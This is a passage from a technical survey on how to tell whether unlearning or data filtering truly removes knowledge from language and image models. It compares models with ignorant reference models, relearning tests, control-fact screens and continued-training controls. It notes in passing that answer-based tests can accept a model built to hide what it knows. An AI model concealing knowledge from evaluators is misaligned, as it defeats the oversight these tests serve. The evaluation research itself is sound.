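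Even so, a model may pass the test without having lost the facts. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, teaching the model some of them might not bring back the rest. The method also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because nobody can divide programming into parts where learning one doesn't help with another.

### Learning rate and general ability

The result of a relearning test depends on the learning rate. If it is very low, neither the model being tested nor the ignorant model learns much, so they look alike. If it is very high, both may soon reach the maximum score, or training may damage them.

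Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measured this with image classifiers. They add up a model's remaining error over the whole of the retraining, where *E*_t is the error on the forgotten data after step *t* and *E*\* is the error of a fully trained model:

delay = Σ_t (*E*_t − *E*\*)

The sum over the whole curve can show differences in relearning speed that a single measurement at the end can miss. For example, if two models both have full accuracy at step 100 but one reached it by step 10, their final scores are the same, while the sum shows which was faster. In experiments where classifiers had to forget whole categories of image, using very small steps made the delays of the different methods similar, although their order mostly stayed the same.

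The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may matter more. With plain gradient descent, adding noise to the weights during unlearning made relearning slower. When Tran and Woo unlearned nudity in an image generator and retrained it with Adam, a more common optimiser, their methods made relearning slightly faster. Combining noise with gradient ascent shortened the delay by 4 to 5 percent. Tran and Woo suspect that Adam caused the reversal, but the model and the task also differed.

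They also aim for the longest possible delay, which is a reasonable goal for a safeguard but a poor standard for removal. An ignorant model eventually learns too, and a model that takes much longer is probably resisting the training. Deeb and Roger tested one such case, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. Lee and colleagues likewise tried several learning rates and reported the fastest relearning at each step, and the ignorant reference model needs the same search.

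General ability is harder to control. A researcher can give both models the same training but can't make them equally good learners. One remedy is to teach them something that neither has encountered, such as the rules of an invented sport. Suppose the tested model gains 0.50 on beekeeping and the reference 0.20, for a relearning ratio of 0.4. On the invented sport they gain 0.30 and 0.20, for a ratio of 0.67. The tested model is evidently the quicker learner in general, and dividing 0.4 by 0.67 gives a corrected ratio of 0.6. That still suggests stored knowledge of bees, but less strongly than the original figure did. (The correction is rough, because a model that learns sports quickly needn't learn about insects equally quickly.)

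### Sentence form and test practice

The wording of the retraining text matters too. The BLUR benchmark had found that closely related text worked better for retraining. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* traced much of this advantage to unequal amounts of training, because the sets of related text were larger and one pass through them gave the model more updates. When every set was given the same number of steps and judged by its best result, most of the advantage disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, even the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text about the character.

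The same researchers then used TOFU's invented authors to separate the effect of topic from that of sentence form. They made a model forget ten authors and asked for the full name of each, given details such as a place and date of birth. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, and a second asked for the full names of different authors. The second set restored far more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for instance, retraining on other questions about the same authors brought back none of the names, but a few updates on full-name questions about different authors brought some back.

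This seems to have happened because unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard wording of the answers. The loss rose more on phrases like "The full name of the author is" than on the names themselves. Training the model on that phrase with other authors restored its access to the stored names.

The two retraining sets differ in how much they need a reference. An ignorant model is very unlikely to produce the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti after retraining on other people's names, so if the name returns, that is good evidence it was suppressed. But the other questions about him contain his name and birthplace. An ignorant model could learn the answer from these, so only a comparison with one would show whether a recovered name was old knowledge.

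As a remedy, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* proposes rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning them. After enough unlearning on the reworded questions, retraining no longer brought the names back. But the rewording also lowered the similarity between the unlearned questions and the ones used for retraining, from 0.45 to 0.22 on a scale where 1 means identical text. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a weaker relearning test. Retraining on questions in several other forms would help settle this.

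Training can raise test scores even if the training text contains no correct facts about the topic. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents that a language model had rewritten to contain false biology. They expected this to lower the scores, but it often raised them. They suspect that the documents made the models generally more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them exploit cues in the questions. Without an ignorant model for comparison, an evaluator could easily mistake a similar rise in a tested model for the return of suppressed knowledge.

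## How tests mistake suppressed knowledge for removed knowledge

A test for removal can pass a model that still stores the topic or reject one that has lost it, and a flawed reference can make either error more likely. With direct questions, a model passes if it shows no more knowledge than the reference. In a relearning test, it passes if it learns the topic no faster than the reference. The test is therefore too easy if the reference shows more knowledge or learns faster than a truly ignorant model of the same kind, and too hard if the reference shows less knowledge or learns more slowly.

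| Fault in the reference | Direct questions | Relearning test |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky (learned some of the topic) | Passes suppression | Passes suppression |
| Too small | Rejects removal, but passes suppression if the evaluator borrows the gap between small models | Rejects removal |
| Less able at the same size | Rejects removal | Rejects removal |
| Unfamiliar with the test format | Rejects removal | Passes suppression if the training text is in the test format, otherwise rejects removal |
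| Chance score | Rejects removal on multiple-choice tests, about right on completion tests | Rejects removal if the training text can teach the answers |

### Why the errors go this way

A leaky reference sometimes answers "propolis", so a model that still stores the topic can match its score. It also has a head start in relearning, which hides the head start of the tested model. (If the leaked knowledge already shows in its answers, the reference has less left to gain, and the relearning test may become too hard instead.)

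*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier that was used as a reference for ignorance but still held knowledge it was meant to lack. The researchers fine-tuned a vision model, pretrained on a large image collection, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Their "retrained" reference started from the same pretrained model but skipped the bird pictures in fine-tuning. It never recognised a bird in the test. When the researchers adjusted the bird features in one of its middle layers towards their values in the original model, it recognised 95.7 to 99.6 percent of the birds, depending on the layer. Several unlearned models reached 100 percent in the same way. Anyone who treated this reference as a model that had never learned about birds would wrongly conclude that those unlearned models had lost their knowledge of them.

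Jang and colleagues conclude that the reference had inherited its bird features from pretraining. Some of the recovered accuracy may have come from the adjustment, which multiplied the difference from the original model by ten. But the adjustment didn't work on every model, and accuracy stayed at zero in one whose later layers the researchers had reset. Starting the reference from a pretrained checkpoint is safe for invented authors, whom no pretraining text mentions, but a beekeeping reference made this way would already contain knowledge about bees.

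A small reference model is worse at ordinary English, so a larger model that has truly lost the topic seems to remember some of it by comparison. The small reference also tends to learn less from the same text. The error reverses if the evaluator uses the gap between a small filtered model and a small unfiltered one as the standard. That gap grew with model size in the medical experiments, so a larger model that still knows some of the topic can seem to have lost it.

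A less capable reference model of the right size, such as an older checkpoint, guesses worse and usually has less background knowledge to connect new facts to. The relearning entry is less certain for this kind of reference, because a model that knows less doesn't always learn more slowly.

A reference model's unfamiliarity with the test format can bias the comparison in either direction. A reference that has never been trained on multiple-choice tests makes poor use of the options, so a tested model with more practice appears to know the topic. If the relearning text consists of multiple-choice questions, the reference learns the format and the topic at once, and its score rises so much that a suppressed model's gain looks ordinary. If the text is plain prose, the reference may learn facts that it can't yet use in the test, which makes real removal look like suppression. The format also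 matters for the tested model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when their format matched that of the unlearning data.

Chance accuracy is too low a baseline for most multiple-choice tests because an ignorant model can beat it by using clues in the answer options. In a relearning test, an evaluator with no reference model in effect assumes that an ignorant model would not improve, which is wrong if the training text contains the answers.

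Chance is still a common target. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) introduces an unlearning method that lowered Llama 3 70B's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 53.0 to 27.6 percent, while its score on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.2 points. Against the paper's chance target of 25 percent, the removal share is 91 percent, although 25 percent may be too low a target for these questions as well.

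Some evaluations are even easier to pass. Yoon and colleagues point to later studies that use TOFU without its retrained model and count a failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. This amounts to a reference score of zero, so a model that refuses every question passes.

### Forty-five experiments with a matched reference

A test can be poor even with a good reference. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung built a matched reference for each of 45 small experiments and ran the same tests on it and on the unlearned models.

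They used nine open models of up to 1.7 billion parameters from five families, with five random seeds per model. They call each combination of model and seed a cell. In every cell, they made an "injected" model by training the base model further on Wikipedia text mixed with eight invented facts, four to forget later and four to keep. They trained the reference model the same way, but without the four facts to forget.

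A researcher could remove the facts to forget perfectly by going back from the injected model to the base model, but this would also lose the facts to keep. The base model had a loss of 6.6 nats on the facts to keep, compared with 2.4 for the reference. This difference of 4.2 nats is the damage from rolling back to a checkpoint from before the topic appeared.

Yang and Yeung then applied five unlearning methods to the injected models at various settings, which gave 820 candidates. Two of the methods were gradient ascent and NPO, combined with training on the facts to keep. A third trained the model to imitate the base model on the facts to forget and the injected model on everything else. The other two changed the weights more directly. One switched off selected weights, and the other subtracted a multiple *c* of the change that the forgotten facts cause when a model trains on them alone:

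θ = θ_injected − *c*(θ_forget-only − θ_base)

The researchers first measured how closely each candidate's predictions matched the reference on phrasings from the training data, a common standard of success. They then tested the candidates that looked adequate on new paraphrases of the facts they were meant to forget. The candidates' loss averaged 2.82 nats below that of a model that had never learned the facts (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), which means they gave the right words about 17 times the probability that such a model would.

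The reference was sound, but the test questions used too few wordings. Gradient ascent, NPO and imitation make particular wordings of a fact less probable, but the model can still give the fact when the question is worded differently. For example, a model might no longer complete "Bees seal gaps in the hive with" but still answer correctly when asked what beekeepers call the resin. Methods that changed the weights directly made models forget more consistently across wordings, but did more damage to the facts that were meant to be kept.

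### Thresholds that the reference fails

An evaluator without a reference might use fixed thresholds instead. Yang and Yeung tried three conditions. A candidate had to pass a screen for remaining knowledge, explained in the section on control facts below. Its loss on the facts to keep could be at most 0.5 nats. It also had to complete a "round trip", in which the researchers retaught it the forgotten facts and checked that its predictions on other material came within 0.5 nats of the injected model's.

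Only 3 of the 820 candidates met all three conditions. This is weaker evidence against unlearning than it seems, because the reference itself met them in only 1 of the 45 cells. The reference passed the screen in 43 cells, met the condition on the facts to keep in 11, and passed the round trip in 7.

The thresholds were stricter than the models could meet. Even the injected model, which had never unlearned anything, had a loss above 0.5 nats on the facts to keep in 41 cells, with a median of 1.20. It also failed its own round trip in 31 cells, because further training on facts it already knew still changed its other predictions, and longer training mostly changed them more. An evaluator can catch such mistakes by running the reference through every condition before judging any candidate.

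### How much references differ from each other

The variation of 0.93 nats between retrainings is a median across model families. Yang and Yeung rebuilt the reference only three times in one cell for each family, so the figure is rough. The retrainings differ partly because of small rounding errors.

Allowing for this variation is fair to the tested model, but it also makes a noisy reference easier to match. Yang and Yeung replaced the fixed thresholds with limits relative to the reference and to the injected model, and set each family's tolerance by that family's variation. Under these limits, 38 candidates in 15 cells passed, 29 of them from the Qwen family, which had the largest variation. When they applied the smallest tolerance of any family, 0.82 nats, to every family, only 4 candidates passed. Averaging several retrained references would make the standard more precise without loosening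 it.

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* gives an example of what varies and what stays the same. It asked three retrained models, which differed only in their random seeds, about the profession of an invented author's father. None of them had ever learned the answer. These are their losses, in nats, on three of the guesses:

| Guess | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
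| A professional videographer | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| A dietitian | 3.4 | 7.2 | 10.6 |

The three retrained models' losses on a single guess can differ by 7 nats, but all three assign the dermatologist a fairly high probability. Unlike any of the retrained models, five unlearned models had losses of at least 13.8 nats on all ten guesses listed for this question.

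To compare whole sets of answers, the same work samples answers *x* from both models and adds two averages:

FADE = average over reference answers of ln[*p*_ref(*x*) / *p*_tested(*x*)] + average over tested answers of ln[*p*_tested(*x*) / *p*_ref(*x*)]

The FADE value is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. Two retrained models also differ from each other, so the FADE value between them is a more realistic target than zero. None of the five unlearning methods reached it.

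Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, applied the same idea to the internal representations of image classifiers. They trained ten reference models to establish a normal range and an eleventh to check it. One unlearned model had 0 percent accuracy on the forgotten category, as a retrained model does. But its representations of those images had an average similarity of only 0.52 to those of the references, compared with 0.80 for the eleventh reference and 0.58 for the original model, so unlearning had made it less like a retrained model. Yong and colleagues treat a result outside the range as evidence against removal, but they don't treat a result inside it as proof of removal.

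The starting model varies as well. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* trained image classifiers with 75 seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on each. For *I* starting models and *J* unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / *J*) / *I*

Repeating the unlearning on one starting model reduces only the variance due to differences between unlearning runs. For one method, the variance in accuracy on the forgotten images averaged 38.6 squared percentage points between starting models and 22.9 between unlearning runs. The mean accuracy over ten runs on one starting model therefore has a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for one run on each of ten starting models.

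The order of training also affects the result of unlearning. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned one of the datasets in the same way from each model. In an 8-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the forgotten responses by 14.9 nats if the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. These models can't all match one retrained reference. The result covers methods that train only on the forget set, so it doesn't apply directly to filtered continuation, but it is still a good reason to train a matched reference in the same order as the tested model.

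### Control facts that nobody taught

The screen that Yang and Yeung used needs no retrained reference. It compares the forgotten facts with control facts, which are invented in the same way but which no model ever trained on. For each fact, the researchers take the tested model's loss *L* on new phrasings and subtract the base model's loss:

Δ(fact) = *L*_tested(fact) − *L*_base(fact)

The forgotten facts should have values of Δ similar to those of the control facts if the tested model has lost them, and lower values if it still stores them.

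Subtracting the base model's loss matters because some invented facts are easier to guess than others. The injected model would be a bad baseline because it had already learned one group of facts, while the base model had learned neither. Comparing the two groups within the tested model also helps separate knowledge from damage, since general damage should raise the loss on both.

Here is an example with three forgotten facts, five control facts and invented losses:

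| Fact | Base model | Tested model | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten 1 | 9.0 | 6.5 | −2.5 |
| Forgotten 2 | 7.5 | 6.0 | −1.5 |
| Forgotten 3 | 8.2 | 6.4 | −1.8 |
| Control 1 | 8.0 | 8.3 | +0.3 |
| Control 2 | 6.4 | 6.2 | −0.2 |
| Control 3 | 9.1 | 9.5 | +0.4 |
| Control 4 | 7.0 | 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Control 5 | 8.8 | 8.3 | −0.5 |

The tested model's losses on the two groups overlap because control 2 was easy from the start, but the three forgotten facts have the three lowest values of Δ. There are 56 ways to place three facts among eight ranks, and only one puts all the forgotten facts at the bottom. If the model knew nothing about either group, all 56 would be equally likely, so the p-value is 1/56, or about 0.018. The model therefore fails this one-sided Mann–Whitney test at the usual threshold of 0.05.

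Testing many candidates at once requires a stricter threshold, because some would fail by luck. For *K* candidates and an overall error rate α, the correction that Yang and Yeung used requires a p-value of at most α/*K* before it excludes anything. With *m* forgotten facts and *n* controls, the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of ways to choose *m* facts out of *m* + *n*. The screen can therefore work only if

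(*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! *n*!) ≥ *K*/α

With 20 candidates and α = 0.05, the right side is 400. Four forgotten facts and four controls can be arranged in only 70 ways, so the screen would pass every model, however much the model remembered. The screen excluded none of the 820 candidates with four controls, but excluded 498 with 16 controls, which allow 4,845 arrangements. Adding controls takes very little compute because the models only process them and never train on them.

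In a final check on held-out phrasings, the screen rejected the injected model in all 45 cells and accepted the reference in 44. But like any test based only on answers, it can wrongly accept a model built to hide its knowledge.

### What passing the screen leaves open

Failing the screen is good evidence that knowledge remains, but passing it is much weaker evidence of removal because the screen flags only losses that are too low. A model distorted so much that its losses are far higher than an ignorant model's passes easily. Among the 322 candidates that passed, the median absolute gap between the forgotten facts and the controls was 1.93 nats. Only 28 percent were within 0.93 nats, the tolerance for counting a model as equivalent to one that never learned the facts.

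With only four facts to be removed, the screen can also miss partial removal. Suppose a model retains two of them, which get the lowest values of Δ, while the other two fall in the middle of the controls. Counting the arrangements gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the model passes even without a correction for multiple candidates.

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, describe a more general version of this problem. Suppose the task is to delete items 1 and 2, but a measure responds only to the loss of item 1. The measure will correctly distinguish a model that lost both items from every model that kept both. The evaluator will see the mistake only by trying the measure on a model that lost item 1 but kept item 2. For a topic like beekeeping, it would be useful to try a test on models that never learned about hives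 but did learn about honey, as well as on a model that never learned about either.

Their experiments also show that finding no difference can be uninformative. They trained 502 models to study the deletion of single training examples. In many cases, their test didn't detect the deletion in the models' predictions, even though they had retrained the models without the example. In some of these cases, a difference was detectable in internal activations.

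### Facts that a model can guess

Using control facts in place of a reference assumes that an ignorant model would find the forgotten facts as hard as the controls. This is reasonable for arbitrary invented facts, but it fails for TOFU, where the model keeps some invented authors and forgets others. Yang and Yeung found that the retrained TOFU model had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, against about 8 nats on new questions and answers used as controls. The screen rejected all 16 candidates with each of three seeds. To pass, a candidate would have had to do far worse on the forgotten answers than a model that had never learned them.

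The answers are easy because much of their wording follows from the question, as in the sentence about Carmen Montenegro. In an example from Shkabrii and colleagues, the original model correctly gives the occupations of an invented author's parents as florist and game developer. The retrained model gives doctor and military officer in a nearly identical sentence structure.

Shkabrii and colleagues also calculate how often predictions would be right if the model's internal state gave no information about the next token. The figure for TOFU is about 1 percent. This is far too low to be a standard of ignorance, because a model that reached it would lose ordinary grammar along with the facts. Answers about the forgotten authors became less fluent at their method's strongest settings.

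Data about the retained authors may reveal more than sentence structure. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* tested this with Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU. Training on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the authors significantly improved its accuracy on questions about others. The researchers attribute this to patterns shared across the dataset, though some of the gain may come from practice with the format.

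Yang and Yeung prove a general limit on such tests. Let τ be the reference's loss on the forgotten facts, and let *X* be everything their selection procedure can measure without the reference, including the losses on control facts and the round-trip results. Under certain assumptions, a procedure that uses only *X* can always choose an adequate candidate if and only if *X* determines τ.

To see why, imagine two cases with identical measurements *X*, where the goal is to remove an invented beekeeper's home town from a model. In the first case, the retained text contains no clue to the town, and τ is 8 nats. In the second, it describes the beekeeper's brother, who grew up in the same house, and τ is 1 nat. The procedure must choose the same candidate in both cases because the measurements are the same. If that candidate has a loss of 8 nats, it is right in the first case but badly distorted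 in the second. If its loss is 1 nat, it is right in the second case but still retains the town in the first.

If *X* does determine τ, the procedure can discard the candidates with a lower loss and choose the one that does best on the round trip. This half of the proof assumes that the round trip identifies a model close to the reference, which Yang and Yeung acknowledge is a strong assumption.

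Researchers can at least estimate whether a fact is guessable before they rely on control facts. They can do this by estimating the headroom, which is the reference's loss on the forgotten facts minus the injected model's loss. The headroom is large for arbitrary facts and close to zero for facts that can be inferred from the retained text. Yang and Yeung estimated it without a reference by putting the supporting evidence in the base model's prompt and measuring the model's loss on the facts. Across 25 experiments with facts of varying guessability, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true headroom. Its average error was 1.7 nats, so it can distinguish guessable facts from arbitrary ones but is too imprecise to replace the reference's loss.

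Shkabrii and colleagues include a test that adds random noise to some training examples, then checks whether the noise correlates with the unlearned model's gradients. The expected result for a model that never trained on the noise is known in advance, because no other text contains clues to the noise. Their method made the noise undetectable while keeping 91 percent of the model's general performance, compared with 63 percent for the best alternative. This is good evidence about removing noise, but noise lacks the connections to other knowledge that make a real topic hard to remove.

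Beekeeping is closer to TOFU than to arbitrary facts, because a model that knows about insects and plant resins can guess some of the answers. The screen also needs a base model from before the topic appeared, and no usable checkpoint is early enough for beekeeping. Invented control facts therefore can't replace a reference model that has learned about insects and resins but never about bees.

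## Control runs for continued training on filtered text

Suppose a developer trains an existing model further on text without beekeeping, and its score on beekeeping questions falls from 43 to 38 percent. The model might have lost some of those points on any text, because further training shifts scores even when nobody filters anything. The fall also doesn't show how far the model still is from ignorance. Separating these effects takes four arms, or groups to compare, as in a clinical trial:

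1. The starting checkpoint, tested as it is.
2. An unfiltered continuation, in which the starting checkpoint trains further on ordinary text that includes the topic.
3. The filtered continuation, with the same number of tokens, the same learning-rate schedule and the same text, except that documents on other subjects from the same sources replace those on beekeeping.
4. A matched reference, trained from random weights without the topic. Its total training is as long as that of the two continued models, and its last stage uses the same text as the filtered continuation.

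With invented scores of 43, 42, 38 and 35 percent, the differences are:

| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint and unfiltered continuation | 43 − 42 = 1 | Extra training on ordinary text |
| Unfiltered and filtered continuation | 42 − 38 = 4 | Leaving the topic out of the extra text |
| Filtered continuation and matched reference | 38 − 35 = 3 | Knowledge that the model still shows from its earlier training |

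The filter accounts for 4 of the 5 points. The unfiltered continuation's score is the better "before" score for calculating the removal share, because that model has had as much training as the filtered continuation and the reference. Using it gives 4/7, or 57 percent. Starting from 43 gives 5/8, or 63 percent, but this attributes to the filter a point that the model would have lost by training on ordinary text anyway.

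The remaining 3 points are uncertain. On a test of 868 questions, like the robust part of WMDP-Bio, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.3 points if the models' errors are independent. The test would need about 2,000 questions for a 3-point gap to be twice its standard error. Comparing the models question by question reduces the standard error, because they tend to fail on the same questions. Repeating the two continuations with other random seeds would show how much of the 4-point difference is due to chance.

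Even a gap of zero would only show that the answers match, so the filtered continuation and the reference should also go through the same relearning test. Equal token counts matter a great deal in this test. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models without training them to predict the capitals of countries, then switched that training on at different points. From the last checkpoint, the models needed 18 million and 30 million tokens to reach a set level. From a checkpoint about two thirds of the way there, they needed 200 million and 183 million. The later checkpoints had only learned more of everything else. A reference that stopped training early would therefore learn about bees slowly, and a model that had really lost the topic would look suppressed because it relearned faster than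 the reference.

An ignorant model can also learn surprisingly quickly. Marosi and Antal trained another 7-billion-parameter model on text with 97 percent of the material on the programming language Rust removed. When they put the material back, the model closed half of its accuracy gap to a model trained on unfiltered text after 9.4 million tokens of ordinary text. The unfiltered model had needed 450 million tokens to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

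### The arms in the Deep Ignorance release

The models that O'Brien and colleagues released supply three of the four arms. These are EleutherAI's scores for them, including LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage:

| Arm | Released model | Robust questions | Completion questions | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Unfiltered, before annealing | 38.3% | 36.1% | 63.0% |
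| Unfiltered continuation | Unfiltered, after annealing | 43.0% | 36.3% | 47.1% |
| Filtered continuation | None | – | – | – |
| Matched reference | Strong filter in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 47.3% |

Somebody would have to train the third arm. The two released models with different filters in the two stages can't replace it, because both had filtered pretraining. Annealing on 50 billion tokens takes 11,921 steps with batches of 4.2 million tokens. This requires about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations, or about 11 hours on the 128 processors that O'Brien and colleagues used.

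The new run has to use the same annealing filter as its reference, which is the strong-filter model in the table if the researcher uses the blocklist alone, or the weak-filter model if the classifier is added. The optimizer state should also match. If it isn't available for the starting checkpoint, it would be safer to repeat the unfiltered continuation too, so that both continuations start with a fresh optimizer. This doubles the amount of training but removes a difference unrelated to the filter.

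Annealing lowered the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score by 16 points. Without the unfiltered continuation, a researcher would probably see a similar drop between the starting checkpoint and the filtered model and blame the filter.

The robust questions raise a different problem, because annealing improved the unfiltered model's score on them by 4.7 points. If the filtered continuation scored 38.3 percent, the same as before annealing, it would have lost nothing that the test can detect. But its removal share, measured from the unfiltered continuation, would be 4.7/7.6, or 62 percent, because the calculation would count what the filter kept the model from learning as knowledge removed.

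Some of the improvement doesn't even depend on the topic. The strong-filter model's score on the robust questions rose from 33.3 to 35.4 percent during its own annealing, perhaps because the annealing text contains a lot of science and worked questions. (With 868 questions, a rise of 2 points could also be chance.)

The completion test is much better suited to this experiment. Annealing hardly changed the unfiltered model's score on it, and the reference is 12 points lower. A filtered continuation that stayed at 36.1 percent would have a removal share of only 2 percent. On any test, though, it makes sense to also report the drop from the starting checkpoint, and to say that knowledge was lost only if the filtered continuation scores below both other arms that learned the topic.

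### Measured forgetting under continued training

No published experiment seems to have all four arms for a topic learned in pretraining, but several have some. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how much old training text a model still copied after training on 30 billion more tokens. The original model, Comma, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed text. Its successor, DFM Decoder, was trained further on a mixture of two thirds Danish text and one third text from Comma's original corpus.

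The researchers gave both models the first 50 tokens of 1,000 documents from the original corpus, sampled ten continuations of each and searched the whole corpus for matches. The share of generations with a copied span of at least 50 tokens fell from 13.6 percent in Comma to 11.4 percent in DFM Decoder. Comma reproduced the document's true continuation in 2.15 percent of generations and DFM Decoder in 1.93 percent, which isn't a significant difference.

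This comparison has a starting checkpoint and a continuation on different text, but no continuation on the original mixture, so the fall could come from the Danish text or simply from training on 30 billion more tokens. It also lacks a model that never trained on the corpus. If such a model copied nothing, the removal share would be 2.2/13.6, or 16 percent. But most of the copied spans came from documents other than the prompted one and usually occurred many times in the corpus, so a model trained on other text might reproduce some of them too, especially standard licences. If it scored 5 percent, the share would be 26 percent.

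Continued training on filtered text might remove more than DFM Decoder's continued training did, because a third of DFM Decoder's new text came from the old corpus. Its continued training was also only 1.5 percent as long as the original training.

The same experiment contains a small case of suppression. With no prompt, DFM Decoder mostly wrote Danish, and only 1.9 percent of its generations contained a long span from the old corpus. A single common English word as the prompt raised this to 6.5 percent, compared with 10.9 percent for Comma with the same kind of prompt. The model still stored much of the English text but rarely reproduced it when writing Danish.

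*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* examined continued training on specialised text by comparing the programming and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family, with the general models they started from. Forgetting was low to moderate in nearly every subject. It was greater in the mathematics models than in the programming models, and it decreased with model size.

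Forgetting here means the share of questions that a model answered correctly before the continuation and wrongly after it, minus the share expected from guessing. With *k* options, and accuracies *a*₀ before and *a*₁ after, the expected share is

(1 − *a*₀)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*₁)

The first factor estimates the share of questions the model guessed correctly at the start, and the second is the chance of missing them later. For accuracies of 43 and 38 percent on four-option questions, their product is 12 percent of all questions. The correction assumes that the two sets of guesses are independent. A continued model probably repeats many of its old guesses, so the formula may subtract too much and underestimate forgetting.

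The study compares each model only with its own starting checkpoint. It has no control run on general text, so it can't separate the effect of specialised text from that of extra training. It also has no ignorant model for comparison, so it can't show how close the forgetting came to removal. The researchers warn that a model that stops giving an answer may still have the knowledge. For example, a programming model asked who was president of the US might answer and then continue with code, which made the answer hard to extract. Including a few example questions in the prompt reduced the problem.

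An experiment with protein models comes closer to testing the lasting effect of earlier exposure. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares models pretrained with and without viral proteins. After both received the same further training on a mixture that included viral proteins, the unfiltered model still ranked viral proteins better, by 0.063 in rank correlation (95 percent interval 0.033 to 0.097). The difference on other proteins was 0.010, which could be chance. The comparison also includes a filtered model trained further without viral proteins, but not an unfiltered model given that same training. That missing arm, the filtered continuation, is also absent from the Deep Ignorance release.

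### Withdrawing a skill after the model has learned it

Marosi and Antal tested a method similar to filtered continuation alongside models that had never been taught the withheld skill. They trained small models, with 9.7 million to 163 million parameters, to predict moves in chess games. Once a model had learned how to respond to check, they continued its training for 8 million or 64 million tokens without training it on those responses. They also applied two deliberate unlearning methods to copies of the trained models. They compared the resulting models with never-taught models that had the same random seeds, at nearly the same background loss, which is the prediction error on everything except the withheld skill.

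When training again included responses to check, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had once had the skill, even when both started from the same score. This range covers all the removal methods combined.

Answers alone can overstate how much has been removed, as an experiment on molecules shows. The models predicted SMILES strings, which write a molecule as a line of characters and use digits to mark where a ring closes. Trained models gave the right digit a probability of 0.86 to 0.91. After continuation without training on these digits, the probability was 0.01 to 0.04, compared with at most 0.002 in never-taught models. Judged by these probabilities, the removal share is at least 95 percent. But never-taught models needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn the digits as models that had learned them before, so most of the apparent removal was suppression.

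The result was less clear in English. Marosi and Antal stopped training models with 300 million parameters on subject–verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are". The share of probability on the right form fell to between 0.65 and 0.74, while never-taught models stayed near 0.5, the level of guessing. The never-taught models then needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens to learn agreement as the previously taught models needed to relearn it, so earlier learning gave little or no head start in some cases.

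In these experiments, Marosi and Antal used loss masking rather than removing text, so the models still processed the withheld moves, digits and verbs as context, which may have helped preserve the skill. Deleting whole documents might erase more. The skills are also quite unlike facts about bees, since a model can know one fact and not another. Still, the results fit Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works much less well when it starts late. They also make it hard to conclude from a low score after filtered continuation that a topic has been removed, unless a relearning test supports it.

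### Planted facts and small models

For many models, nobody can afford to train the matched reference. The starting checkpoint and the two continuations are still useful because they show how filtering changed the score. They don't show how far that score is from the score of a model that never learned the topic, so that gap has to be estimated another way.

One low-compute substitute builds on the screen that uses never-taught control facts. A researcher trains a copy of the starting checkpoint on a few dozen invented facts about beekeepers, continues training that copy on the filtered text, and then compares its answers about the planted facts with its answers about similar ones it never saw. This tests how well the continued training erases recent facts, not what it does to the model's older knowledge of bees. As with other invented facts, failure is the informative result, because if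 the planted facts survive, the continued training has probably removed little of the real topic.

A series of small filtered and unfiltered models gives an actual estimate of the reference score. Compute-matched loss is one way to extend such a series. Marosi and Antal offer another, which starts from the large model's own scores. They work with odds, the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. If a model trains on a fraction *f* of the examples of a skill, their formula is

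odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0)

Odds(1) is the odds for a model trained on all the examples, and odds(0) is the odds for a model trained on none of them, at the same background loss. A pair of small models gives the ratio of odds(0) to odds(1). Multiplying the large model's odds by this ratio predicts the odds it would have if it had never been trained on the examples.

Suppose the ratio in the small models is 0.13 and the large model gives a right answer a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives predicted odds of about 0.2 without the topic, or a probability of 0.16. This method is worth trying because, in chess, the ratio depended on background loss but showed no trend with model size. However, a large model usually reaches a lower background loss than any of the small ones, and the ratio keeps falling as the loss falls, so the researcher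 has to extrapolate.

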